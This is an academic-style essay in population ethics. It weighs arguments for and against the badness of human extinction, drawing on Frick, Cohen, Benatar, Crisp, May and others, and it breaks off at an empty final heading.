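Frick could reply that the value belongs to humanity as a whole, and that it gives us a reason to have enough children to sustain humanity but no reason to have more. Similarly, someone who wants an old wood to survive will plant saplings where trees have fallen, but need not want the wood to spread into the next valley. "Enough" is vague, but it is vague for forests too, and people still preserve them. Each individual also has a value of their own, which calls for other responses, such as not killing or degrading that person. Given this distinction, Frick's position seems consistent.

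If people should have children partly so that humanity will last, then the children are, uncomfortably, partly a means to the survival of something else. Nobody minds treating saplings this way, and few people would mind it with children who are glad to be alive, but it is much more troubling if the children's lives are wretched. Fanciullo notes that Frick briefly discusses a case in which our nearer descendants would have lives not worth living. Frick thinks this would presumably outweigh or cancel the reason to ensure humanity's survival, which suggests that he accepts some limit on sacrificing people for the sake of humanity.

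### Keeping a valuable thing when a better one is available

Frick's argument leaves open what to do if something even more valuable could take humanity's place. In *Rescuing conservatism*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defended a bias in favour of keeping what is valuable, even when something of greater value could replace it. He called this conservatism, though he was a socialist and the view has little to do with party politics.

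Suppose a gallery could acquire a slightly better painting only by destroying one it already has. Someone who cared only about the total amount of beauty in the world would approve. Cohen holds that there is reason not to destroy the old painting, because it is a particular valuable thing and not a mere container for beauty. A conservative in his sense will therefore sometimes accept less value overall.

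Cohen gives three grounds for the bias, according to a review of his collection *Finding Oneself in the Other*. Something can have particular value, which is value as the specific thing it is. It can also have personal value because of its relationship to someone, like a wedding ring that its owner would not exchange for a finer one. Finally, we should accept some things as given instead of treating everything as material to shape. All three could apply to humanity. The first gives a reason not to replace humanity with wiser or happier beings, and the second gives those of us who are human a further reason. The third counts against gradually redesigning people until they become something else.

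None of these reasons is absolute. In a passage quoted in *The Truth in Conservatism* (Harry 2007), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, Cohen declines to say how far we should act on the conservative truth when it conflicts with other truths. A follower of Cohen could therefore accept a replacement for humanity if the improvement were great enough, but Cohen does not say how great it would have to be.

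A critic might say that this bias is just people's ordinary attachment to what they know. It is good that we would not swap our friends for better ones, but it does not follow that the swap would make the world worse. It also seems strange that so much should depend on who came first. If the wiser and happier beings had existed before us, Cohen's reasoning would have supported keeping them and never creating us.

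In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel (2021) distinguishes three ways of justifying the conservative intuition and prefers one he calls object-affecting conservatism. The name suggests a parallel with person-affecting views. If the gallery destroys the old painting, that object loses its existence, but no object loses anything if the better one is never painted. This idea might repair the comparison between extinction and an individual's early death. That comparison seemed to need someone who loses the later centuries, and humanity itself could be what loses them. But a species or a civilisation has no experiences of its own, so it is doubtful that anything can be bad for it in the way death is bad for a person.

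Cohen also thought his conservatism was incompatible with the view that we should always bring about the best outcome. Mogensen replies that the two can be compatible, because a ranking of outcomes can give weight to how long valuable things last. If Mogensen is right, a conservative can hold that human extinction would be a bad outcome even if an asteroid caused it and nobody had done anything wrong.

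### The only known moral agents

There is a separate argument for one ability on Frick's list, responding to moral reasons. In *Technology and Responsibility*, the philosopher Hans Jonas (1973) claimed that earlier ethics never had to consider whether humanity should continue. Its rules, such as loving one's neighbour, were for people who lived at the same time and could affect one another directly, and it left the distant future to chance or providence. The effects of modern technology spread across the planet, build up and cannot be undone, so people can now destroy the conditions for human life. Jonas thought that the survival of the species was "more than a prudential duty of its present members".

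Hans Jonas proposed a new imperative, to act so that the effects of one's action are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". This echoes Immanuel Kant, who told people to act only on principles that they could consistently will everyone to follow. But Jonas held that consistency could not supply a duty to keep the human race going, because there is no contradiction in the idea that the series of generations ends. He thought the duty had to come from outside the series, and that its ultimate basis could only be metaphysical. In a later book, *The Imperative of Responsibility*, he found this basis in responsibility itself. He argued that humans are the only beings we know of who can be responsible for anything, and that their first responsibility is to ensure that such beings continue to exist.

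Jonas's duty applies to people who exist now, so it is no objection that nobody would be left to fail in it if humanity died out. But he still needs to explain why there should be responsible beings at all. One reason might be that animals and other living things need someone to look after them, but then humanity's value would be instrumental and would depend on how well it looked after them. Alternatively, it might be good in itself that some beings can recognise that a thing is wrong and refuse to do it. Many people will find this attractive, but it is hard to see how to argue for it with someone who doesn't.

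Ord makes a similar point in *The Precipice*. He writes about humanity because humans are "the only beings we know of that are responsive to moral reasons" (quoted in Finneron-Burns). If humanity fails, he says, the push towards what is best or just will vanish from the world.

Ord also argues that our survival may have cosmic significance. If there is no other intelligent life, our extinction would leave no part of the universe able to understand the rest of it, or to change any of it because the change would be right. Nothing would be left that could protect life from harm or help it flourish on other planets.

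This argument depends on humans being the only moral agents in the universe. If moral agents are common, human extinction would leave plenty of others. Nobody knows whether they are, so someone who thinks there is a one-half chance that we are alone might give the argument about half the weight it would otherwise have. Distance makes the condition a little easier to satisfy, because humans might be the only moral agents in our part of the universe even if others exist in galaxies too far away ever to reach it. But being alone today would not be enough, because if another intelligent species were likely to evolve on Earth after us, our extinction might only interrupt the history of moral agency.

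Frick's and Cohen's arguments depend less on our being alone in the universe. If geologists discovered a second canyon as grand as the Grand Canyon, the first would still be worth preserving. Likewise, the existence of alien poets and scientists would not make humanity worthless, although it might make its loss less terrible. Ord's argument is also less closely tied to human beings, because it gives us reason to keep moral agents in existence whether or not they are *Homo sapiens*.

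### Does the welfare of future lives do all the work?

Fanciullo argues that welfare alone better explains why extinction would be bad. He applies the total view to humanity's future and calls this the welfare aggregation view. He contrasts it with "additional value views", which also count something besides welfare, such as humanity's final value. Another example is Kaczmarek and Beard's suggestion that extinction would wrong past people who made grave sacrifices for future generations. Fanciullo finds these views initially more attractive than his own, but thinks they face problems when the additional value conflicts with welfare.

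To keep early deaths out of the comparison, Fanciullo supposes that humanity goes extinct because people stop being born, with the last person dying around 2200. He thinks this is clearly better than a future in which people go on being born indefinitely but every life is miserable, with no chance of improvement. He also expects Frick and others to prefer extinction if every future life would be just barely *not* worth living, and to prefer survival if every future life would be just barely worth living.

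Improving one life at a time turns the slightly bad future into the slightly good one. Halfway through, the good lives exactly balance the bad ones. The welfare aggregation view implies that this halfway future is exactly as good as extinction. If humanity also has final value, the halfway future should be better than extinction. In his key case, Fanciullo makes one slightly good life in the halfway future slightly bad, so that total welfare falls just below zero, and asks whether survival is still better than extinction.

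If the answer is no, he says, humanity's supposedly great value is no more than the difference between one barely good life and one barely bad life. If the answer is yes, there must be a point, as more lives get worse, at which extinction is no longer worse than survival, and he sees no principled way to locate it.

A defender of final value could also say that survival and extinction are "imprecisely equal" when total welfare is slightly negative. Fanciullo explains this with an example from Parfit. Perhaps neither Einstein nor Bach was the greater genius, and one more brilliant paper by Einstein would not have changed that. In that case they were not exactly equal, or the extra paper would have put Einstein ahead. But as welfare falls further, survival must at some point become definitely worse than extinction, and Fanciullo again asks where that point is.

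His treatment of the first answer confuses when a value is present with how large it is. Suppose that humanity's survival is worth 80 units as long as total welfare is not negative, and nothing otherwise. Suppose also that future lives would have a total welfare of 50, and that saving humanity would reduce the welfare of living people by 100. Considering welfare alone, the loss is greater than the benefit. If we include humanity's final value, the benefit rises to 130, and saving humanity is worth the loss. So a value that vanishes when total welfare becomes negative can still be large enough to change a decision. The real problem with this version is that one slightly worse life could eliminate all 80 units, which is hard to believe.

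The second answer avoids that problem. If humanity's final value is a fixed amount, survival stops being better than extinction when the net badness of the lives equals that amount. We don't know where that point is, but it isn't arbitrary. Nobody can say exactly how much inconvenience a language's survival is worth either, yet few people conclude that languages have no value of their own. Fanciullo accepts that he has not shown additional value views to be false, and that the relevant facts about value may be hidden from us. He claims that we should be suspicious of such views, given that the welfare aggregation view gives a straightforward answer in every case.

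Those answers require us to count the welfare of people who would otherwise never exist, and anyone who adds up welfare in this way has to accept the repugnant conclusion. Frick defends neutrality about adding happy people, so he need not agree that equal numbers of slightly good and slightly bad lives balance out to zero. Neutrality has serious difficulties, but Fanciullo's example does not add to them.

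The argument therefore shows that people who believe in humanity's final value have said little about its size, but not that welfare accounts for all the value of humanity's survival. The size matters in practice because a totalist who accepts Sagan's estimate already counts so much future welfare in favour of survival that final value would have to be enormous to make much difference. Final value matters more to someone who gives the welfare of possible people little or no weight.

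### Could final value outweigh misery?

Jonas held that humanity ought to go on even if there were persistently more unhappiness than happiness, and even more immorality than morality. In Fanciullo's miserable future, that would require generation after generation to live lives not worth living so that there would still be people, which hardly anyone could accept. But Jonas asks for the permanence of *genuine* human life, which may rule out some of the worst futures. Fanciullo also stipulates that there is no chance of improvement, and people are never in a position to know that. It is much easier to believe that humanity should persist through some bad centuries when later ones might be good, although this leaves open what we may do to the people who live in the bad ones.

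Mogensen doubts that conservatism can justify survival even in less extreme cases. Cohen's bias applies only to things that are valuable on the whole. Cohen thought this excluded an unjust social arrangement, for example, even if it is valuable in some respects. If the future would contain so much suffering that a total utilitarian would recommend extinction, Mogensen considers that strong evidence that humanity is not valuable on the whole, in which case the conservative has no reason to preserve it.

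That inference may be too quick, because a thing can have bad effects without being less valuable in itself. A painting that countries have gone to war over may still be a masterpiece. But misery is part of human lives, not just an effect of them, and people often inflict it on one another, so it is difficult to admire humanity as a whole while treating the suffering as a separate matter. Final value could plausibly make humanity worth preserving when good and bad are nearly even, but Frick, Mogensen and Fanciullo all seem right that it could not justify a future that was mostly misery.

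### Valuable to us, or from any point of view?

Even if humanity is worth preserving, its survival may have value only for human beings. Finneron-Burns considers this possibility, drawing on Bernard Williams's distinction between what matters to us and what matters from the cosmic point of view. Whether humans or other beings create art and science might not matter from the cosmic point of view, but it could matter to us because we feel kinship with our own kind. This would be personal value in Cohen's sense. Frick's argument is more ambitious because it implies that anyone who understood humanity's abilities, human or not, should be able to see their value.

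Suppose humanity were about to die out peacefully, with nobody suffering or dying early, and explorers from another planet could easily prevent it. If Frick is right, they have some reason to do so, just as people have a reason to save a coral reef or another culture's temples. If humanity's value is only personal, they have no such reason. It seems natural to think they would be mistaken not to care. But we are human, and our judgement may be a product of the kinship that Finneron-Burns describes.

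Human beings have a reason to preserve humanity whether it is valuable in itself or only valuable to them. The difference matters more when humanity's survival is bad for others, because human attachment to humanity gives those others no reason to accept the harm. Anyone defending humanity's survival to everyone it affects therefore needs the more ambitious claim that humanity is valuable in itself, and must then consider what humanity has done. Robert Nozick wrote in 1989 that, after the Holocaust, it would no longer be "a special tragedy" if humankind ended, because the species had lost its worthy status. Mogensen suggests that Nozick meant it is no longer fitting to value humanity as a conservative might value the Grand Canyon.

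Nozick's verdict seems too sweeping. Most people who have ever lived had no part in the Holocaust, and future people will have had none. Humans also still have every ability on Frick's list. The Holocaust was a crime and not merely a disaster because the people who carried it out had one of these abilities, the ability to respond to moral reasons. But someone who admires humanity for this ability must also consider how people have used it.

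Conservatism also gives a further reason for doubt. If species and ecosystems are valuable as wholes, the argument for preserving humanity applies to them too, and humans are destroying them. Mogensen cites estimates that mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians have been dying out over the past 500 years at least as fast as in the five great mass extinctions, and that total losses could be comparable within as little as 300 years. New forms of life have always evolved after such events. Today's tropical rainforests, for instance, arose because of the asteroid impact that caused the most recent one. But conservatives want to keep the particular valuable things that already exist. If they would refuse to exchange humanity for something better, they cannot excuse the loss of other species by pointing to what might evolve in their place.

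## Would the world be better without humans?

Nozick thought that the end of humankind would be no special tragedy. Pro-extinctionists think it would be an improvement, but their reasons differ, so refuting one argument doesn't refute the others. Some think no life is worth starting, however well it goes. Some think human lives could be good but mostly aren't, or that the worst are so bad that the rest can't make up for them. Others object only that humans do too much harm to other living things.

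### Killing everyone or having no children

Hardly any pro-extinctionists want to kill anyone. Benatar approves only of a "dying-extinction", in which people stop having children and the last generation grows old and dies, and not of a "killing-extinction". According to Crooked Timber's *Better Never to Have Been* (2008), he thinks there is a powerful moral reason to bring about extinction by permissible means, which include choosing abortion but exclude murder and forced abortion. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, a loose network for which the American activist Les Knight has spoken since 1991, asks people to have no children but opposes mass suicide and compulsory population control. Its slogan is "May we live long and die out". One exception is the Gaia Liberation Front, a fringe group that considers humanity a cancer on the biosphere and has called for everyone's murder.

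A pro-extinctionist can consistently rule out killing. Most people think a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five others with the organs. This restriction is harder to defend for someone who judges acts only by their results. R. N. Smart made this point in 1958 against negative utilitarianism, the view that one outcome is worse than another if it contains more suffering, however much happiness it also contains. He argued that using a weapon that could kill every human instantly and painlessly would spare them all their later suffering. Mogensen replies that Smart overlooked other animals, which would go on suffering. Negative utilitarianism favours the end of all sentient life, but it does not clearly favour the end of humans alone. Few philosophers now accept negative utilitarianism.

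A dying-extinction would do some harm too, because the last people would grow old with nobody younger to nurse them or keep the power stations running. Almost everyone would also have to agree to it, since a small group who kept having children could repopulate the Earth. Pro-extinctionists who reject killing and coercion can do little more than have no children themselves and try to persuade others.

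### Benatar's asymmetry

Arthur Schopenhauer, the nineteenth-century German pessimist, thought that a blind will drives all living things ceaselessly. In his view, wanting is painful, and getting what we want brings only brief relief before boredom or the next desire. He wrote that it would have been much better if the sun had produced as little life on Earth as on the moon. His psychology seems too simple. Hungry people often enjoy their hunger on the way to a good dinner, and some pleasures, like an unexpected smell of lilac, satisfy no earlier want. His remark is also about whether life should have begun, so someone could agree with him about the past and still expect the future to be better.

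Benatar's best-known argument does not depend on how much people suffer. Benatar, in *Every Conceivable Harm*, compares a situation in which a person exists with one in which that person never does:

| | The person exists | The person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present, which is bad | Absent, which is good |
| Pleasure | Present, which is good | Absent, which is not bad |

Benatar uses "good" in the right-hand column to mean better than the pain on the left, and "not bad" to mean no worse than the pleasure on the left, because nobody exists to miss that pleasure. Never existing therefore has an advantage when it comes to pain, but existing has no advantage when it comes to pleasure. He concludes that coming into existence is always a harm, even if the life is long and blissful and its only pain is a single pinprick.

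The claim about absent pleasure is the one most people will want to reject. Benatar defends it by saying that it best explains four common judgements:

- We have a duty not to create people who would be miserable, but no duty to create people who would be happy.
- It is strange to have a child for that child's own sake, but not strange to avoid having one because the child would suffer.
- Parents can regret, for a suffering child's sake, that they had the child. Nobody can regret, for a happy child's sake, that the child never existed.
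- It is right to be sad about people suffering in distant places, but there is no need to mourn the happy people who might have lived on an uninhabited island.

The philosopher Thaddeus Metz explains the first judgement more simply, by proposing that we may start a life if and only if it would be worth continuing. Benatar answers that this merely restates the judgement, and that his own claim explains all four. He has a point, since most rival explanations deal with the judgements one at a time. But a totalist, who thinks absent happiness is a loss, may prefer giving up some of these judgements to accepting that everyone's birth was a misfortune.

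One can also accept all four cells of the table and reject the conclusion. Draper (2023), in *Benatar and Beyond*, suggests that pain is bad whether or not the person who would feel it ever exists, while pleasure has value only if the person exists at some time. Suppose Jane would have an exceptionally happy life with some pain in it. If she exists, her pleasure counts, and by that standard her life is much better than never existing. If she never exists, her pleasure has no value and only the avoided pain counts, so by that standard her non-existence is better. Draper thinks we have no reason to prefer either standard, so neither outcome is better and they are not equally good. Benatar could insist on using only what the two standards share, which is the badness of pain. Draper objects mainly that this contradicts the common-sense belief that very good lives are not worse than none. The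 objection is unlikely to persuade Benatar, who rejects that belief, but it shows that his conclusion needs a further premise.

Mogensen (2021), in *Do not go gentle*, has a reply that should trouble Benatar more, because it starts from his own concession that a life with no suffering would be no worse than never existing. In the example, Dora could have either of two lives, each with two periods. In the mild life, she has 1 unit of pleasure in each period and no pain. In the mixed life, she has 5 units of pleasure in the first period and 1 unit of pain in the second. The mixed life seems better for her than the mild one. If so, the mixed life cannot be worse than never existing. Otherwise the mild life would also be worse than never existing, which Benatar denies.

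Benatar could escape in two ways, but neither is attractive. He could deny that it is ever worth accepting some pain for greater happiness, but then nobody would have reason to endure a cold climb for a marvellous view. Or he could say that pleasure can make up for pain when we compare two lives, but not when we compare a life with never existing. He would then have to hold that the mixed life is better than the mild life and worse than never existing, although the mild life is not worse than never existing.

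### From the harm of birth to extinction

Benatar's table does not by itself show that extinction would be better. If every birth harms the person born, and extinction would prevent all future births, it may seem to follow that it would be "better, all things considered, if there were no more people". But the table concerns only what is good or bad *for* the person who might exist. As Draper notes, Benatar says explicitly that he is not asking whether the world would be better with that person in it. A happy life might improve the world even if it didn't benefit the person living it. Benatar therefore needs to show either that such impersonal value does not exist or that it is too small to outweigh the harm.

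Many people who reject Benatar's argument accept a weaker asymmetry, on which adding miserable people makes the world worse but adding happy people is neutral. The greediness of neutrality already casts doubt on any inference from this to extinction, and Mogensen has a more direct argument against it. It uses three possible worlds:

| World | Anna | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna alone | 5 | does not exist | does not exist |
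| Two modest lives added | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| A bad life and a good life added | 5 | −1 | 5 |

The world with the bad life and the good life seems better than the one with two modest lives, because the same people exist in both and Cara gains 4 units while Ben loses only 2. By neutrality, the world with only Anna is not better than the world with two modest lives. So it is not better than the world with the bad life and the good life either, even though Ben's life there is not worth living.

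Someone drawn to the asymmetry because misery seems especially urgent may deny that Cara's gain can justify lowering Ben's welfare below zero. That position is coherent, but it adds a claim that misery has special weight, which is not part of the asymmetry. Mogensen's argument shows that people can accept the asymmetry without welcoming extinction, but it does not show that extinction would be bad.

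### Are human lives good enough?

Even if lives can be worth starting, most actual lives might not be. Pessimists point to war, torture, hunger, poverty, and illnesses that end in months of pain. Some also count moral evils. For instance, Knutsson (2022) argues that six types of acts and character traits are bad in themselves, apart from any suffering they cause, and that they are common and will remain so.

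People's own reports of their happiness are much more positive. In a 2014 international survey that Mogensen cites, about 32 per cent of respondents described themselves as very happy, and nearly 84 per cent as very or quite happy. The share who were very happy reached 67 per cent in Mexico and 64 per cent in Uzbekistan, neither of which is among the world's richest countries. The fact that someone is poor is therefore not enough to show that their life is bad.

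Benatar thinks people overrate their own lives. They may have grown used to hardships that would horrify an outsider, or they may compare themselves with neighbours who are no better off. Surveys also tend to miss those who are too ill, young or closely confined to answer, and everyone who has died of hunger or violence. But someone who has grown used to a hardship may really suffer less from it, so adaptation doesn't always make people overrate their lives.

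Better data would not settle the dispute, because even if everyone reported their feelings perfectly, we would still have to decide how many happy lives, if any, make up for one wretched life. Counting wars and diseases would not settle that either, and it leaves out whatever was good in the lives of the people affected. Both kinds of evidence describe the past and present, but nearly all the people whose existence depends on our survival would live in the future.

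Late in his life, in the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit asked whether human history would turn out to have been worth all its suffering. He leaned towards yes, though Mogensen calls the discussion brief and inconclusive. Parfit was hopeful mainly because life may continue for billions of years, on Earth and elsewhere, and our descendants may eventually abolish suffering. Past misery would then be a tiny part of the whole, although its victims would gain nothing from other people's later happiness.

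Parfit claimed only that such a future is possible, and Ord likewise describes humanity's potential without predicting that people will fulfil it. Mogensen observes that a pessimist can accept that humanity has this potential and still expect people not to fulfil it. Parfit's judgement is therefore a good reason not to give up on the future while it is so uncertain, but it does little to support confidence that the future will be good.

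### Crisp and the hour of torture

The Oxford philosopher Roger Crisp is less hopeful. In *Would extinction be so bad?* (2021), he imagines an asteroid that will end all life on Earth and asks whether someone who could deflect it should. He borrows a test from the philosopher C. I. Lewis, who proposed judging an outcome by imagining living through all the experiences in it. If God offered Crisp the chance to live through every pleasure and pain still to come, he would decline. To avoid such large numbers, he then considers a smaller choice, between immediate extinction and an hour of torture by electric shock followed by pleasure and other good things. He thinks it reasonable to hold that no amount of good could make up for that hour.

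In a longer paper, *Pessimism about the Future*, Crisp calls such a gap in value a discontinuity. Some people think that no amount of lemonade on hot days could be worth as much as reading a Jane Austen novel, or that a year of agony is worse than any number of years with a sore fingernail. If gaps like these can exist between two goods or two evils, Crisp sees no reason to rule them out between an evil and a good.

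One objection is that we could turn the sore fingernail into the torture by very small steps. At some step, a slightly higher voltage would have to turn a pain that enough pleasure could outweigh into one that nothing could. Crisp compares this with baldness, since we can know that one man is bald and another is not without knowing how many hairs make the difference. Another objection divides the hour into 3,600 separate seconds and scatters them across an extremely long and happy life. It would seem foolish to choose death to avoid an occasional terrible second, yet the seconds add up to the same hour. Crisp replies that we may be underestimating what they add up to, and that torture also involves dread and humiliation, which we can grasp only by imagining a longer stretch of it. The point about dread is more convincing, but it suggests that enough pleasure might compensate for the physical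 pain alone.

Most of us are poor judges of torture because we have never experienced it. People who have suffered agony may be poor judges too, once it is over. Crisp quotes the nineteenth-century writer Harriet Martineau, who endured terrible pain from a tumour and found that, when it stopped, she could remember only that it had occurred. He allows that someone being tortured is also badly placed to appreciate everything else in life, and that some experience might be so good that no amount of suffering could outweigh it. He claims that pessimism is at least as reasonable as optimism or suspending judgement, not that it is true.

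Crisp also suspects that people want to deflect the asteroid partly out of bias towards the way things are. To test this, he asks whether they would allow a new world to come into existence with many billions of excruciating lives and many billions of excellent ones. He suggests that those who hesitate should be more willing to let the asteroid hit. A follower of Cohen would disagree, because we can have reason to keep a valuable thing that we would have had no reason to create.

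Crisp's asteroid would kill every creature that can feel. If only humans disappeared, other animals would go on dying of hunger, disease and injury, some in agony. An argument for ending all sentient life therefore supports human extinction only with a further argument that fewer animals would suffer without us. Crisp concludes that pessimists may agree with optimists about protecting sentient life on Earth, though for quite different reasons.

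### What humans do to other living things

In *Would Human Extinction Be a Tragedy?*, the American philosopher Todd May (2018) argues tentatively that our extinction would be a tragedy and might also be a good thing. He compares humanity to Oedipus or King Lear, who do serious wrong and still have our sympathy. He thinks that animals would suffer much less without us. Humans are wrecking ecosystems by changing the climate, taking over others as the population grows, and breeding millions of animals for lives of misery on factory farms. He weighs this against human reason, art and science, which would all disappear with us.

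To weigh the two sides, May asks how many human lives it would be worth sacrificing to save Shakespeare's works, and answers that even one innocent life would be too many. If great art cannot justify one human death, he reasons, it can hardly justify what we do to animals, unless humans matter vastly more than animals. But people who would refuse to kill for Shakespeare may think it wrong to kill an innocent person for such a purpose, whatever the plays are worth. Many of them would also refuse to kill someone to spare a million chickens, and it would not follow that the chickens' suffering was unimportant. The example is therefore better evidence about the limits on killing than about the worth of the plays.

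In his 2018 essay, May also leaves out ordinary happiness when he weighs human good against harm. He includes it in his 2024 book, *Should We Go Extinct?*, along with people's ability to reflect on their lives and shape them. As evidence of the harm, May writes in his summary of the book, *5 Vital, Moral Questions About Perpetuating the Human Race*, that Americans slaughter about 8 billion chickens (roughly 24 per person), 130 million pigs and 32 million cows a year. He adds that the average American eats a whole cow a year, but his own total works out to about a tenth of a cow per person.

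Since nearly all these animals are chickens, the answer depends heavily on how bad a chicken's life is. Mogensen cites sharply different assessments of chickens bred for meat. One writer describes birds that never see the sun and are so top-heavy that they spend most of the day lying in dirty litter, where many develop blisters and sores. The agricultural economists Norwood and Lusk concede that the birds' lives are short and dull but deny that the farms cause suffering on a large scale, noting that the birds have ample food and water and that only about 5 per cent die before slaughter. If these lives are only slightly bad, Mogensen suggests, someone might reasonably hold that the best human lives are so good that no number of chicken lives could outweigh them. This view reverses Crisp's claim about torture, and it is suspect because it is convenient for people who eat chicken.

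The effect of humans on wild animals is even harder to judge. Mogensen cites estimates that the number of land vertebrates fell by an average of 28 per cent over about forty years, and the number of marine vertebrates by 22 per cent. If wild animals mostly have good lives, this is an enormous loss of welfare. But many species produce vast numbers of young, almost all of which die before they can breed. Some writers conclude that most wild animals have lives not worth living. If they are right, human extinction would allow more of those lives to begin. The evidence is far from conclusive either way.

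In a 1981 paper, Paul Taylor argued that every living thing, plants included, has moral status, and he remarked in passing that the community of life as a whole would probably greet our extinction with a hearty "Good riddance!" His objection to humanity does not depend on suffering, since on this biocentric view it can be wrong to destroy a meadow even if nothing in it feels pain. But humans are living things too, so their lives also count. Pond insects might be better off without frogs, yet few people would conclude that frogs ought to die out. Frogs do not threaten the rest of the living world, though, so the comparison does more to justify our existence than the way we behave.

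### Reform, and suffering in nature

The obvious reply to May is that humans could behave better. Current Affairs' *Against Human Extinction* (2018) asks why people shouldn't just stop destroying the world. In his later work, May agrees that they could. He proposes cutting back factory farming while helping poor people who depend on cheap meat. He also proposes expanding women's education and employment, which would slow population growth and therefore deforestation. He thinks asking whether we should go extinct makes these reforms more urgent.

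Knight objects that people who reformed might relapse. He may be right, and a prediction about whether the world would be better without us must rest on what humans will do rather than what they could do. But reform has a clear advantage over voluntary extinction as advice, because anyone who could persuade all of humanity to have no children could surely persuade it to give up factory-farmed meat, a far smaller sacrifice.

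Humans are also the only animals that could deliberately reduce suffering in nature, for example by vaccinating wild animals or planning relief for them in a drought. In about a billion years, the brightening sun will threaten the biosphere, and Ord argues that only our descendants could save it. Human extinction would end any chance of such help. How much that matters depends on whether people would ever help on a large scale, and on whether wild lives are good enough to be worth prolonging.

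Humans have a poor record with animals. Mogensen notes that this may also be a bad sign for any artificial minds that people come to live alongside and regard mainly as tools. Such minds would be easy to copy, so they could one day far outnumber today's chickens.

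## Does the worth of humanity's future lie in knowledge?

When May weighed the good in human life against the harm people do, he counted reason, art and science among the good. Some people who want humanity to last would rank discovery first. They hope someone will find out how life began, or what most of the universe is made of, and if humanity dies out soon, perhaps nobody ever will.

At the end of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit discussed people who care less about happiness than about Sidgwick's ideal goods of science, art and moral progress. In a passage Finneron-Burns quotes, he wrote that for them "what matters most would be the highest achievements of these kinds", which would come in future centuries. Parfit was explaining why such people would agree with utilitarians about the two wars, but he also shared their hopes. He thought progress might be greatest in the least advanced field,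 which he took to be ethics without religion, because so few people had worked on it.

The forecast is more likely to hold for science than for art, because physicists can start from what Newton and Einstein discovered, but poets cannot start where Shakespeare stopped. An ordinary physicist today can therefore solve problems that Newton could not.

Moral progress is a less certain reason for humanity to survive than it seems. Mogensen takes seriously the idea that justice is valuable only because it excludes injustice. If so, a world without people would already have all the justice that matters, and extinction would achieve what moral reformers are working towards. The same argument doesn't apply to knowledge, because a world without people would have no understanding, even though it would also have no ignorance.

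### Peaks, totals and averages

Perfectionism is the view that excellence in pursuits such as science, art, politics and sport is good in itself, whether or not it makes anyone happy. Mogensen illustrates it with Achilles, who could have a short, glorious life at Troy or a long, contented one at home. Thomas Hurka's *Perfectionism* (1993) is the standard modern statement of the view. On his "narrow" version, the good consists in developing to a high degree the capacities central to human nature.

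To compare whole futures, a perfectionist has to combine the achievements of different people somehow. Suppose we could score each person's achievements, and consider three tiny futures:

| Future | Who lives in it | Highest score | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short golden age | 10 people at 50 | 50 | 500 | 50 |
| Long competent age | 100 people at 20 | 20 | 2,000 | 20 |
| Lone genius | 1 person at 105, 49 people at 5 | 105 | 350 | 7 |

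Which future ranks first depends on the measure. Mogensen reads Parfit's passage as ranking outcomes by their greatest single achievement, which favours the future with the lone genius. On that measure, humanity's survival matters only if someone will eventually surpass everyone so far. If nobody ever surpasses Einstein, another million years of good science would add nothing. Hurka criticises this way of ranking, and few people who love science would accept it once they saw what it implies.

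Hurka thinks averages are more plausible for achievement than for welfare. Mogensen illustrates this with Francis Ford Coppola, whose film career might have been a greater achievement if he had retired to make wine after *Apocalypse Now* in 1979. But averaging can count against survival. Suppose 100 people have lived so far, with an average score of 30. The long competent age would lower the average for all of history to 25, so someone who goes by the average should prefer humanity to stop now.

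That is hard to believe. Weak late films may spoil a career because we judge the career as one person's work, but a competent chemist in the next century does not diminish Newton's achievements. Adding up the scores avoids this problem, but it implies that enough people counting blades of grass would outweigh the discovery of relativity. Hurka also considers views on which further achievements add less and less value. A view like this is probably the best option for a perfectionist, though it makes a very long future less valuable than Parfit's readers might expect.

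Narrow perfectionism, which ties excellence to human nature, also faces a problem. In H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine*, the traveller meets the Eloi, small and incurious descendants of humanity who have adapted to a life of ease. Mogensen points out that creatures who evolved this way would not fail to fulfil their nature, so narrow perfectionism seems to give no reason to regret what they had lost. Someone who finds their ignorance regrettable would do better to value knowledge directly, rather than as the fulfilment of human nature, whatever that happens to be.

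### Business left unfinished

Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, develops another reason to regret an early end to humanity, that it would leave important business unfinished. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett suggested something similar in 1978, as did the policy scholar Bruce Tonn in 2009, when he asked how much risk of extinction is acceptable. Knutzen stresses how recent humanity's great advances are. People began to abolish legally entrenched hierarchies barely 200 years ago, relativity and quantum mechanics are about a century old, and scientists decoded the human genome only about 20 years ago. Someone who considers these dates may see extinction as like the death of a person whose work was just beginning to go well, before thinking of the future welfare it would prevent.

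On Susan Wolf's influential account, a person's life has meaning when they are actively engaged in worthwhile projects and care about them. Humanity's history might have meaning in a similar way if generations can share a project.

Later generations sometimes finish projects that earlier ones began. In 1716 the astronomer Edmond Halley explained how to measure the distance to the Sun by timing the passage of Venus across it from different places on Earth. The next passage was due in 1761, when he would have been 104. He died in 1742, and expeditions in 1761 and 1769 carried out his plan. Halley had left instructions for his successors, who knew they were continuing his work and wanted to answer the same question. Astronomers who had never heard of him might have had the same idea and got the same answer, but they would not have finished his project. In Frick's case, where each generation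 starts from scratch, there could be many clever astronomers but no projects shared between generations.

Halley's successors had an obvious reason to continue, since the question was worth answering and he had already worked out how. They would have had that reason even if they had found his method on an unsigned sheet of paper. They also seem to have had a further reason, for Halley's sake, because their voyages turned his paper from a suggestion into the first step of a great measurement. Economists warn against continuing a bad project because of the effort already put into it, but that is no objection to finishing a good one. The further reason adds to a project's worth but cannot replace it, so if the distance to the Sun had been of no interest, nobody should have sailed to Tahiti for Halley's sake.

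This argument does not depend on how many people there will be, since a small population that continued to do physics would be enough. It also explains why losing some long futures would be no great loss. A regime that banned inquiry would leave humanity's questions unanswered just as extinction would, however many contented subjects it had. Owen Clifton, in a paper whose abstract Queen's University published, objects to utilitarianism on the grounds that a dystopia may contain more total happiness than a utopia, yet failing to postpone extinction would matter terribly only if the future were utopian. He asks whether the value of rational activity better explains this difference.

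However, the argument fails for many projects. Ridding the world of malaria is a worthwhile shared project, but it gives humanity no reason to survive, because nobody would have malaria after extinction either. Much of what people find most worth doing helps other people or animals, so the reason to finish it depends on there being someone to help. Only projects with a different purpose, such as working out the laws of physics, give humanity a reason to survive that does not already assume people will exist.

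### What past people could complain of

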